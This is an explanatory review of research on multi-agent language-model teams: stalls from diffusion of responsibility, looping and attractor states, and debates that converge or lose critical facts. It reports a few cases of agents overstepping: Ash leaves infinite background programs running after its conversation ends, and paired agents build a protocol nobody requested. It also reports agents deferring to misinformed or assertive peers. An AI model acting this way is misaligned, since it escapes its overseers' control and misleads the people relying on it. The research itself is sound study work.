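| Agents know the release manager's priority order | 97% | 67% |
| The same, and the last in the order withdraws | 83% | 95% |
| Lead and agents know the order | 45% | 67% |
| The same, and the lead's first message drops the last change | 95% | 96% |

A lead without guidance made things worse. The order alone was enough for Opus 5, while Sonnet 5 also needed a rule about who withdraws. The last four rows have only four or five episodes per model, so the smaller differences between them may be due to chance. The coordinator did not know the release manager's order either, so it is again a weak standard for the teams that knew it.

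In the clinic, stricter instructions worked without a lead agent. The best set required every agent to book a same-day visit for an urgent patient rather than send them elsewhere, to act on what it heard about a patient who was not on the line, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. All three sets tested contained the stricter booking rule, so its separate effect is unknown. These results come from an intervention, unlike the counts of which agents held which facts, and they support the view that Opus 5's agents mainly lacked a clear duty to act.

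### What a plain rerun rescues

In the group-order task, agents have 21 minutes to place a shared food order or book a trip. One user has a request that affects the others, such as ordering only side dishes to stretch the budget. In 13% of Opus 5's team episodes and 5% of Sonnet 5's, the group never decided and the episode ended with no order or booking.

More often, one agent finished too early. A message reaches an agent only after its current turn ends, so an agent can place the order before it has read the request. Across four models, somebody had sent the request to the ordering agent in 94–99% of completed episodes, but it was in that agent's context in only 47–67%. Groups honoured the request 56–68% of the time when it was there and 19–36% when it was not. That is an association, so Paliskara and colleagues also ran an experiment. They took 142 failed Opus 5 episodes and 186 failed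 Sonnet 5 episodes and ran each again from the beginning, both unchanged and with different remedies:

| Rerun | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order while the ordering agent has unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on each item and confirmation by each user's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Reruns with a lead rescued nearly half of Opus 5's failures, but unchanged reruns rescued almost as many, so most of that improvement can't be credited to the lead. The message check rescued about 28 percentage points more than unchanged reruns for Opus 5 and 32 more for Sonnet 5. These percentages exclude reruns that ended without an order, which could overstate the benefit of a check that blocks orders. But at least 119 of the 142 Opus 5 reruns with the message check were counted, so the check would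 have rescued at least 61% even if all the others had failed.

The evidence that the check helps comes from an intervention, but the explanation for why it helps is less firm. After the researchers adjusted for whether the request had reached the ordering agent in each episode, 10 points of the gain for Opus 5 and 17 for Sonnet 5 remained unexplained. The experiment also doesn't show whether the check could free a group that is already stuck, because every rerun started from the beginning.

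Written house rules told agents to consult everyone and leave other people's items alone. On new episodes, these rules raised success from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5, but they helped less than one might expect from a rule enforced by software. Agents still made over 90% of the harmful edits to other users' items before any message from the owner's agent.

### When the agents share one goal

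*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which all the agents had the same goal. Respect for another user's interests may be why an agent leaves that user's job or appointment alone, but it is a less plausible explanation for inaction here. A manager agent and eight coders built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible with the given data, so somebody had to choose between safety and cost.

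Programs built by a team caught fewer cases than those built by a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. Each coder on a team had its own module to write, but teams tested the complete program on patient data less often than single agents did, and they less often tried to fix the harm they found.

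Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model check the transcripts for three steps: whether anyone tested the complete program, noticed harm, and tried to fix it. Across models, single agents caught 24 points more cases than teams. The difference shrank to 18 points after statistical adjustment for the first step, to 17 after adding the second, and to 4 after adding the third. Much of the loss therefore seems to come after an agent has seen the problem, although the split depends on the order in which the steps are added. The result is also correlational, and the labelling model had access to the outcome of each run. In a second task, building a news recommender, the same steps consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

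The interventions give stronger evidence. Putting one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points on average. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. Neither telling every coder that it was personally responsible nor having agents review one another's work reliably closed the gap. Diffusion of responsibility would predict this, since agents who share a duty can each still expect another to act.

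Every team in these experiments ran on a single model, so the results do not show whether a team of different models would hesitate less. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) found that accuracy fell more steeply in groups of models from one family than in mixed groups, but it measured how well agents reason in the presence of others, not whether they act.

### Pairs that act past each other

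A team can also perform badly when every agent has a clear duty and carries it out. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks, each consisting of two features to add to the same code. Each agent worked on one feature in a separate copy and could message its partner. A pair succeeded if its changes merged and passed the tests for both features. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features.

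Here, neither agent took responsibility for making the two features work together. In one example, an agent asked its partner which approach it preferred and got no answer, and both continued with assumptions that may have been incompatible. In a manual review of 50 failures, the most common cause, at 42%, was that an agent had been told what its partner was doing but worked as if the partner were not doing it. As in the clinic, agents received the information but did not act on it.

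Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps. They reduced conflicts between edits for most models but made no significant difference to success, because agents that agreed on who would edit which lines could still disagree about what the code should do. The conflict rate was 29.4% when an agent sent a plan in its first turn and 51.5% otherwise. This difference held at nearly every level of difficulty, but planning may not have caused it, since the agents chose whether to plan.

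In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that fall is expected if each added agent brings another feature that must work. If features succeeded independently at the per-feature rate implied by the two-agent result, three agents would succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. The observed fall is steeper, which suggests that coordination problems also lowered success, but it is not evidence that agents stopped acting.

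### A thousand agents that finished

Large teams of identical agents do not have to stall. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, a November 2026 post by Zhang, Peng and colleagues, describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. No researcher directed them during the run.

The harness, the software and instructions around the agents, supplied much of what the stalled teams lacked. It made one agent the lead. Its instructions were to divide the work, and the other 999 had instructions to expect tasks from it. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes in a database that all of them could write to at once. Each had its own workspace, and an automatic grader checked every proof submitted to the shared repository. The harness also sent the lead 19 reminders of the remaining time, each with encouragement to continue.

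The agents also had a head start on the mathematics. They received 60 statements to prove, 59 of them milestones on the way to the theorem, along with a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 smaller results that were already proved. Those results came from the first complete formal proof, which Claude produced in 11 days of largely autonomous work, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Zhang and colleagues report that early attempts at that proof failed because the agents working on it lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. Those agents recovered after moving to a platform that showed which unproved pieces were ready to work on.

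Most projects are harder to divide into parts than a proof in which a computer can check every step. One successful run also cannot show which parts of the harness were necessary, though it does show that different models were not, since all 1,000 agents ran on the same model.

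## Conversations and revision cycles that repeat

Agents with clear duties and no lock to wait for can still repeat themselves. They may keep sending each other the same message, restoring each other's old code or passing a task around in a circle. The tendency starts within a single language model, because repeating a piece of text makes the model more likely to produce it again.

### How repetition feeds itself

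A language model writes by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. If a sentence is already in that text, the model usually gives it a higher probability. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) measured this by putting copies of a sentence in the context. After ten copies, every model tested was significantly more likely to produce the sentence again, and even a single repeated token had some effect. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found a stronger effect for sentences that were probable to begin with. A model that always picks the most probable token writes such sentences, so it is especially likely to repeat its own output.

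In a group, the repetition passes through several agents. Suppose the coder in the billing team ends a message by offering further help. The orchestrator adds the message to the shared context, and the reviewer reads it and ends its own reply with a similar offer. The coder's next prompt contains two offers of help, and a round later it contains four. Each new message also pushes the list of failing tests further back in the record. This can happen if each agent simply continues the pattern in its prompt, even if neither copies itself.

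The repetition can be verbatim or reworded. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, an informal post on the Alignment Forum, gives examples of both from 30-turn conversations between two copies of one model. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 began by discussing climbing and ended up repeating the same remark to each other about how gyms grade their routes. Two copies of OLMo, an open model, exchanged farewells full of harbours, tides and stars, with slightly different wording each time.

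A program can find verbatim repetition by comparing strings. Reworded repetition is harder to catch. *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) distinguishes it as a problem of meaning, in which the agent varies its words but revisits the same ideas without getting closer to its goal. Asking for new wording may not help. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites experiments by Wang and colleagues in which repeated paraphrasing settled into a cycle between two versions of a text.

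Training seems to affect which kind of repetition appears. The Alignment Forum post tested OLMo at several stages of training. Late in supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example replies, every conversation got stuck repeating the same text verbatim. After the model was further trained on preferences between replies, the conversations were much more varied. This is only tentative evidence, because there were about five conversations per stage.

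### Why reasoning models loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times, so their results leave out reworded repetition.

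At low temperature, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on the written reasoning of the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30%, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. A model that had learned to imitate QwQ-32B perfectly would loop no more than QwQ-32B does, so Pipis and colleagues concluded that errors in learning are a key cause. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on harder problems, in 51% of its attempts at the hardest and 13% at the easiest.

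To find out how such errors turn into loops, the researchers trained small models on an artificial maze, in which a starting point leads to a junction with five branches and one branch ends at the goal. In the first experiment's training examples, the next move was the correct step with probability 0.7 and a jump back to the start with probability 0.3. A model that had learned these probabilities perfectly would go straight to the goal under *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable option.

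The correct branch at the junction was hard to learn, though. A model that can't tell the five branches apart splits the 0.7 evenly among them, giving each 0.14. Jumping back is easy to learn and keeps its 0.3, so it becomes the most probable move. The model then repeatedly walks to the junction and jumps back to the start. In general, if a model can't distinguish *n* possible steps and the easy step has probability *p*, the correct step gets (1 − *p*)/*n*. The trained model reached the goal in 5.48% of mazes, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random. When the branches were shorter, the model could learn the correct one, and the looping almost disappeared.

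Pipis and colleagues call this *risk aversion*. It happens because a hard step loses probability to similar-looking alternatives while an easy step keeps its probability, not because the model is cautious.

The second experiment removed that difficulty. The training examples picked a branch at random and returned to the start after every dead end, so a perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 20%. The trained model was off by only about five percentage points, but its errors were correlated over time, so a branch it slightly favoured on one visit to the junction tended to stay the favourite on the next. Under greedy decoding, the model entered its most-visited branch about 12 times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of mazes.

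Copying its own earlier choices does not fully explain the model's errors, because they persisted even where there was nothing to copy. Under greedy decoding the model never takes its second-ranked branch, yet that branch stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, compared with 80% for the first-ranked branch. When the researchers changed the training examples to favour untried branches, the model stopped repeating branches and always reached the goal.

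Two traces from OpenThinker3-1.5B resemble these experiments. On one problem, the model kept re-deriving an easy fact about two-letter words in different ways, then got stuck repeating one statement word for word. On another, it made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started over and made the same mistake again. These are selected examples, and the paper acknowledges that the possible causes can't be separated as cleanly in real models as in the maze.

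The loops also got harder to leave the longer they lasted, as the model assigned a higher probability to each repetition. The researchers reproduced this in the first maze by making one in every thousand training examples a pure loop. These examples were too few to change how the model started, but once it began to loop, the probability of jumping back rose towards 1.

### What carries over to a group

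Models should also become more likely to repeat text as repetitions build up in a group conversation, because the effect depends on what is in the context and not on who wrote it. If anything, a group gives each agent more repeated text to read. Errors are probably also correlated when all the agents run on one model. A reviewer that is a copy of the coder may favour the same wrong branch, so starting over with the reviewer in charge could repeat the same mistake.

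Risk aversion also has plausible counterparts in agent teams. Thanking a colleague, restoring the previous version, and passing on a ticket are easy steps that fit almost any situation, while the step that would solve the problem is specific and hard to find. This is an analogy, since Pipis and colleagues tested one model at a time.

These looping rates do not apply directly to groups of agents. They were measured in fairly small models at low temperatures, and higher temperatures reduced the looping. The models also worked alone and received no new text from outside. An agent that runs the billing tests receives output that no agent wrote, and a changed error message in that output can interrupt a repeating pattern.

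A new agent can sometimes make progress from a context in which another gets stuck. In a further test, the researchers cut off OpenThinker3's text on the two-letter-word problem just before the final loop and had its teacher continue from there. The teacher didn't loop, even with greedy decoding, and made substantial progress. But the teacher was a much larger model, so the test doesn't show that a different model of similar size would have done as well.

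### Thanks, goodbyes and mutual deferral

In the simplest group loop, agents keep talking after the work is finished. *MARG* (2024), a system in which a leader agent and several workers review scientific papers, had this problem. The leader would thank the workers for their feedback, the workers would say it was welcome, and the leader would thank them for their responses. The agents typically ended up sending identical messages over and over. The designers made the program detect duplicates and tell the agent not to send them again.

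Li, Hammoud and colleagues had described the same courtesies a year earlier in *CAMEL* (2023). They paired two copies of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, one acting as a user who gave instructions and the other as an assistant who carried them out. Some pairs thanked each other or said goodbye endlessly. In some cases the agents recognised they were in a loop but still couldn't get out.

The prompts may have contributed, because they told the assistant to end every solution by asking for the next request, even when nothing was left to do. Li and colleagues gave the user agent a marker for declaring the task done and capped conversations at 40 messages. They did not report how often the loops occurred or compare conversations with and without the marker. *CAMEL* therefore shows that the problem existed in 2023, but its explanation that the agents lacked a way to stop is only a reasonable guess.

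Agents can also defer to each other before any work has begun. In the Alignment Forum post's climbing conversation, the first copy of GPT-5.2 offered advice and asked what kind of climbing the second did, at what level and with what aim. The second replied that it didn't climb, offered its own advice and asked much the same questions. Both were acting as assistants, and neither had a user's needs to describe. The post's author also tried giving one of two copies of xAI's model Grok the user's role, but the conversation still escalated into frenzied messages in capital letters about fantasy football and video games.

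### Two copies of Claude

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes the best-known case of conversations that repeatedly drift toward the same themes. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal prompts, such as telling them they had complete freedom. In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then moved on to profuse gratitude, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had turned to spiritual themes, emoji or near-silence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

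The researchers called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, that a system tends to move towards from many starting points. The pattern was too consistent to dismiss as an anecdote, but the system card does not establish its cause.

When the agents could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually finished before the spiritual phase. The late stages therefore appeared mainly when the program kept prompting the agents for another message. This fits the guess in *CAMEL* that agents need a way to stop, but it doesn't explain why the conversations moved towards spirituality rather than another topic.

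A possible explanation, proposed in Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, is that a small bias grows each time a model builds on its own output, as a slight tendency becomes a caricature when a model redraws an image repeatedly. Different models do drift in different directions, as this explanation would predict. In the Alignment Forum post's conversations, GPT-5.2 tended to design frameworks and procedures. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a secondhand summary of later tests, Claude Opus 4.6 most often ended up discussing whether its own behaviour was a performance.

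Ko and Geiping tested the idea more systematically with 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. Debates between copies of the same model started similar and moved towards a region of style and content typical of that model. This also happened when the agents had neutral roles instead of opposing ones, and repeated runs ended in comparable regions. Their main separation score is weaker evidence because, although it is above one for every model, it would be above one for any data. The distance they calculate between two models' endpoints already includes the spread within each model. The study measured where conversations settle but did not test whether they repeat.

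An open-ended chat has no task to stagnate on, but Claude also drifted when it had a specific task or role, which makes the drift more relevant to working groups. This happened within 50 turns in about 13% of Anthropic's automated audits. In one, an auditor had been drawing Claude into planning a criminal network, and the conversation ended in short, mystical verses.

Noticing the drift doesn't necessarily end it. In another conversation from the Alignment Forum post, Claude Sonnet warned Grok that they were only iterating on their own outputs. Grok agreed, but the two went on to exchange nearly empty messages. This is a single conversation, but it shows that two different models can also get stuck.

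### A coder and a reviewer undoing each other's work

Revision cycles are more costly than courtesies because every message looks like work. In the billing team's rounding dispute, suppose the program has to split a $10 fee into three equal lines. The coder and the reviewer could proceed like this:

| Step | Agent | Action | Program afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coder | Rounds each line to the cent | A: three lines of $3.33, total $9.99 |
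| 2 | Reviewer | Rejects it because the total is a cent short | A |
| 3 | Coder | Rounds only the total | B: total $10.00, lines of $3.3333 |
| 4 | Reviewer | Rejects it because the lines show fractions of a cent | B |
| 5 | Coder | Restores the rounding of each line | A: three lines of $3.33, total $9.99 |

The program has gone from A to B and back to A. Both objections are correct, and a third version with two lines of $3.33 and one of $3.34 would satisfy them both. But it is easier to address the latest objection by restoring the earlier version.

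Many orchestrators limit the number of turns an agent may take, but this may not stop a coder and a reviewer from repeating a cycle of submission and review. Suppose each agent gets ten turns per submission, and the count resets whenever the coder submits a new version. Each submission uses only one turn from each agent, so neither reaches the limit and the cycle can continue until the money runs out.

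If the coder keeps alternating between versions A and B, a limit of ten turns for the whole job would stop the agents only after the coder had produced each version five times. The customer would get version B only because the coder happened to produce it on the last turn. The same limit would also cut off a coder whose ten edits had each fixed another test. The sequence of program versions shows the cycle, but the agents' turn counts don't. A single return to A may be harmless, since programmers often undo a change after learning something new. It is a stronger sign of a loop when the same version draws the same objection again.

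Keeping a record of earlier reviews can help end the cycle or prolong it. If the orchestrator calls a fresh reviewer each time, that reviewer sees version A without knowing that an earlier one rejected B, so it has no reason to avoid asking for B again. A reviewer with the full record can see that both requirements must be met at once. But the record also contains more and more examples of the agents switching between A and B, which may make another switch more likely.

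*Adversarial Review* (2026) proposes separating review from editing. A reviewer and a critic agree on a written review before the main agent edits the code. This should prevent edits based on one reviewer's mistaken opinion. The process ends only if the reviewer finds no flaws on its first pass and the critic agrees immediately. Otherwise, the main agent makes a new version and a fresh review begins. That rule alone would not end the rounding dispute, because A and B each have a real flaw that a fresh reviewer could find.

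Reviewers can also object to code that works. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as writers and reviewers on 116 programming problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run the code. Review did not help when Claude had written the draft. Helpful reviews typically fixed a small flaw, while harmful ones replaced a working draft with one that failed. Each draft got only one review, so the experiment could not produce a full cycle, but it shows how a review can make a good version worse.

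### Handoffs without an owner

Agents can also pass a task around in a circle without changing the program. Suppose the agents working on the billing test with the impossible invoice date can now assign tickets to one another. The coder passes the ticket to the tester, the tester to the reviewer, and the reviewer back to the coder, each for the same reason it left the date alone before. After thirty handoffs, each agent has used ten turns and the date is still wrong. In a larger circle, each agent would use fewer turns over the same number of handoffs, so a per-agent turn limit would be reached later. Requiring the first agent that receives the ticket a second time to resolve it would end the circle, provided that agent has the authority to change the test.

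A conversation can also have no agent responsible for ending it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried to create such a conversation between Ash and Flux, two agents running on Kimi K2.5. The agents had memory, email and Discord accounts. A researcher told each agent to answer every message from the other with a comment and a new question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

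In this case, neither agent ended an open-ended assignment that had stopped serving any purpose of its owner. It was one conversation between one pair of agents, and it doesn't show that agents fall into endless conversations by themselves, because they were following the researcher's instructions, which contained no stopping point. It also wasn't a livelock, because the agents moved on to new material and designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, which nobody had requested. The exchange used little compute, at fewer than 7,000 tokens a day.

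An earlier incident had prompted the experiment. The agents' owner saw them replying to each other, panicked and took Flux down. It later turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep the agents writing.

Shapira and colleagues made three other attempts to cause a loop, and two of them ended quickly. In one, they asked Ash to check its files until nothing had changed, and it stopped after about three minutes. In another, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second Flux and began posting its source code so the two could compare, but it resolved the confusion in about six minutes. In the third, they asked Ash to keep updating a file while also watching it for changes. Ash started two background programs, announced that the setup was complete and ended its turn. Both programs were infinite loops, and they kept running on the server when there was no longer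 a conversation to monitor.

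## Debates that stop improving answers

A debate can stagnate because the agents reach consensus too early, or because they keep replying to one another without changing their answers.

In 2023, Du and colleagues proposed having copies of a model criticise one another's answers until they agree, hoping this would improve reasoning and factual accuracy. Liang and colleagues saw debate as a remedy for a confident model that has stopped producing new ideas. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) describes agreement as the goal in Du's work and a risk in Liang's.

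### How copying weakens a vote

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. A majority vote is therefore right 64.8% of the time.

Now suppose two of the agents copy the third before they vote. The vote is unanimous, and it is right 60% of the time, as often as the copied agent. Each agent is as accurate as before, but the group's accuracy has fallen by 4.8 percentage points because when one agent is wrong, the other two are wrong as well and can't outvote it.

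If all three agents adopted the majority's answer instead, each would be right 64.8% of the time, the same as a vote on their first answers. The discussion would seem to have helped if these agents were compared with a single agent, even though it added nothing beyond the vote. The vote is the fairer comparison because it separates the benefit of having several agents from the benefit of letting them talk.

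### A model in which debate is neutral on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) presents a general model of this problem. It represents an agent's belief as a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. To reply, the agent draws a set of probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution defined by those numbers, then uses these probabilities to pick an answer. On average, the chance of each answer is its number divided by the total. After each round, the agent counts how many agents, including itself, gave each answer and adds these counts to its numbers.

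For example, three agents might each start with 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, which gives them a 60% chance of being right. These are the possible results of one round:

| Right answers in the round | Chance | Each agent's new numbers | New chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6 and 2 | 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5 and 3 | 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4 and 4 | 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3 and 5 | 37.5% |

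If you weight each new chance by how often it occurs, the average is exactly 60%. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a *martingale*. Individual debates move towards or away from the truth, but the gains and losses cancel out on average.

The counts behind each agent's belief also grow every round, so each new set of answers changes the belief less. Three wrong answers lower a 60% belief in the correct answer by 22.5 points in the first round but by only 9 points in the fifth. Agents therefore tend to stay near the beliefs they happened to reach in the early rounds, which is one way a debate can stagnate.

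Debate can make the group's vote less accurate even when it leaves each agent's accuracy unchanged. If the agents in the table vote again after one round, the vote is right 64.2% of the time, down from 64.8%. If they start with 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 3 and 2, the other agents' answers outweigh each agent's own starting beliefs, and the vote's accuracy drops to 62.6%.

The result depends on several assumptions, including that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. This holds if the agents start out identical and all read one another, but Choi and colleagues show that it can fail if the agents are arranged in a line or a ring and read only their neighbours. If the agents differ but all read one another, a single agent's belief can drift, but the group's pooled belief remains a martingale if each agent's starting numbers add up to the same total.

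The model also assumes a fixed list of answers and gives every answer the same weight, regardless of the argument behind it. Equal weighting is the most disputable assumption, because a debate is supposed to give good arguments more weight than bad ones. The theorem shows that agents gain nothing on average if they respond only to how many others gave each answer, not that arguments are useless.

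Two later papers change this part of the model. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents also report their confidence. If confidence tends to be higher for correct answers and other agents take it into account, belief in the right answer rises on average. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents trained to judge the discussion in a way that favours the truth. According to *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, more varied first answers improve the group's starting chance of success but leave the later rounds as neutral as before.

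### Debate against a plain vote

Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a small open model. These are the average accuracies when every agent read every other agent's answers:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

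The vote also took fewer model calls, five per question compared with fifteen for two rounds of debate, including the first answers. Debate did slightly better on a few benchmarks, such as professional medicine for Qwen, and much worse on others. On arithmetic, Qwen's vote was right 99% of the time, compared with 67% after five rounds of debate. In a smaller test with three GPT-4 agents, the differences were less than two points.

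The martingale model fits these debates only roughly. Between the first and fifth rounds, the average accuracy of the individual Qwen agents changed by about one percentage point or less on four benchmarks. It fell on the other three, most sharply on formal logic, from 49.4% to 40.5%. Choi and colleagues describe the trends as essentially flat, which understates these declines. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent working alone scored 81%, but the debating agents' average was already down to 54% in the first round. If that first-round figure was measured after the agents had read one another's answers, then the first exchange, which the comparison above leaves out, lowered accuracy more than all the later rounds combined.

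A more direct test gives the model stronger support. The researchers ran the next round of a debate five times from the same point and compared the average accuracy of those runs with the accuracy before the round. In six such comparisons on formal logic, the difference was at most 2.3 points. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a separate benchmark, also found that accuracy levelled off or fluctuated over further rounds. Adding agents helped more than adding rounds, though unevenly. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy was 53.4% with either two or four agents and 56.6% with six.

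Choi and colleagues then modified the debate to favour correct answers. In one version, an agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised Qwen's five-round average from 70.8% to 82.9%, above the plain vote. However, this method requires the answer key, so it can't be used in practice, and part of the gain comes from giving each agent several attempts and saving the first success. In one practical version, agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority. In another, they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. These versions averaged 75.2% and 75.8%, recovering most of the accuracy lost in debate but still falling short of voting without debate.

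### Creative work that improves over rounds

Some debates keep improving their answers. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that quality rose from round to round when agents wrote stories, argued a case, proposed scientific ideas or solved practical problems with odd household objects. That test used Creative-MAD, their variant of debate that keeps the agents different. Ordinary debate also did better than choosing the best of five independent answers, by 2.5 to 9.4 points out of 100 across two models and four benchmarks.

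Nguyen and colleagues point out that creative tasks break the martingale's assumptions, since there is no fixed list of answers and quality varies continuously. This explains why improvement is possible. A likely reason it happens is that the prompt told agents to combine the best parts of one another's work. Agents can do this with stories, for example by taking the setting from one draft and the ending from another, but not with multiple-choice answers.

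But debate doesn't always help with open-ended tasks. When Choi and colleagues had agents summarise 30 news articles, scores changed little over three rounds. The scores measured how many words a summary shared with a reference, so they could have missed real improvements. In the creative study, a language model judged quality, and its preferences matched the human majority in 81% of comparisons. Quality improved by that measure, but separate runs of ordinary debate produced more similar work than separate runs without debate.

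### What agents lose without a group

Agents with shared training can converge even if they never communicate. Copies of a model have the same biases, which a persona or an assigned opinion may hide only temporarily. To separate this convergence from the effect of discussion, Fadel and colleagues paired every group run with a solo run, in which the same 25 agents started from the same first replies but each then saw only its own earlier text.

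The agents had roles such as nurse or shop owner, and their assigned opinions were balanced between the two sides. They ran on one of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or left-right politics for ten rounds. A different model scored each reply from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for), and the researchers measured the spread of opinion as the variance of these scores.

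The solo agents' variance fell by 44% on average, with almost all of the drop between the first and second rounds. The groups' variance fell by 70% to 86%, depending on which agents could read one another, and ended lower than that of their solo counterparts in 98 of 108 runs. Without the solo runs, researchers would have attributed the groups' entire loss of variance to discussion.

In 53 runs, every agent that still held a view ended on the same side, and in 21 of these they all ended at the same extreme. The groups therefore didn't drift towards a compromise, since a balanced group whose agents simply averaged their opinions would have finished near neutral.

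The solo loss may overstate the effect of training. Only the first prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion, so removing that instruction could account for some of the drop in the second round. Fadel and colleagues also didn't compare the final opinions with what the model would say without a persona.

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents opposing positions on yes-or-no questions, let them talk, and also asked the same model directly for its own view. The group's final majority matched that view in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, the topic and the pattern of communication. This suggests a moderate pull toward the model's own view. A team of different models may not escape this pull, since different models share many errors.

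### Deferring to a majority or a confident peer

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) cites earlier work in which discussion led weaker models to defer to more assertive ones, models to abandon correct answers after invalid objections, and similar models to settle on a shared majority view.

An agent can adopt the majority's answer without the reasoning behind it, in which case its vote adds no evidence. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) examined medical debates that had reached the correct answer and selected, from each of two benchmarks, the 50 cases in which the agents' reasoning matched least. In 11 of these cases on one benchmark and 15 on the other, an agent had adopted the majority's answer and given no reasoning steps.

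A single misinformed agent can also sway a group that has the facts to correct it. Wan and colleagues gave one agent an opposing stance and false information about a news story, and gave the others accurate information. When all the agents could read what the others wrote, 58.9% of the final outputs contained the false information. GPT-4.1, the model behind the agents, had recognised all of these falsehoods when it had the full article.

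### Facts that drop out of the discussion

Agents can also come to agree because they stop mentioning the facts that made them disagree. In the billing team, the tester might report that an invoice test fails at 11 p.m. on the server but passes at noon. If the other agents call this "time problems" and the tester adopts their phrase, the latest messages no longer include the most useful clue.

Wan and colleagues measured this kind of loss in 710 moral disputes from Reddit and 1,044 news issues. A language model divided each background text into short factual statements and marked those that could change the judgement. Each agent received some of the statements and an assigned position, and the agents then talked for three rounds. On the news issues, when everyone could read everyone else, these shares of the critical facts still appeared in at least one agent's message:

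| Model | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.9% | 43.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 84.9% | 72.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 92.4% | 80.0% | 71.5% |

Before the discussion, the agents' messages contained nearly all of the critical facts. Rewriting the messages explains only part of the loss that followed. GPT-4.1 agents lost 67.8% of the critical facts in discussion, but 19.2% when they went through three rounds without reading one another's messages.

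The study also scored how well each agent kept its own facts, and these scores fell further. They are harder to interpret because they also fall when an agent picks up another agent's facts, which is what discussion is supposed to achieve. Some shortening is useful too, and human annotators agreed only moderately on which facts were critical.

The agents' positions converged as the facts disappeared. Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but barely changed how many facts they retained, so a group can keep disagreeing and still lose the evidence for its disagreement. A team of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts, while a team of three GPT versions kept 35.7%. But groups that used only one of the mixed team's models kept about 53% to 56% on average, so most of the advantage probably comes from including models that retain more facts anyway.

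To test whether the lost facts mattered, Wan and colleagues chose less controversial moral cases that a single model had judged correctly with the full text. After discussion, the group judged 19.2% of them wrongly. Some of these errors may be due to chance, since a model that judged a case correctly once might not do so every time.

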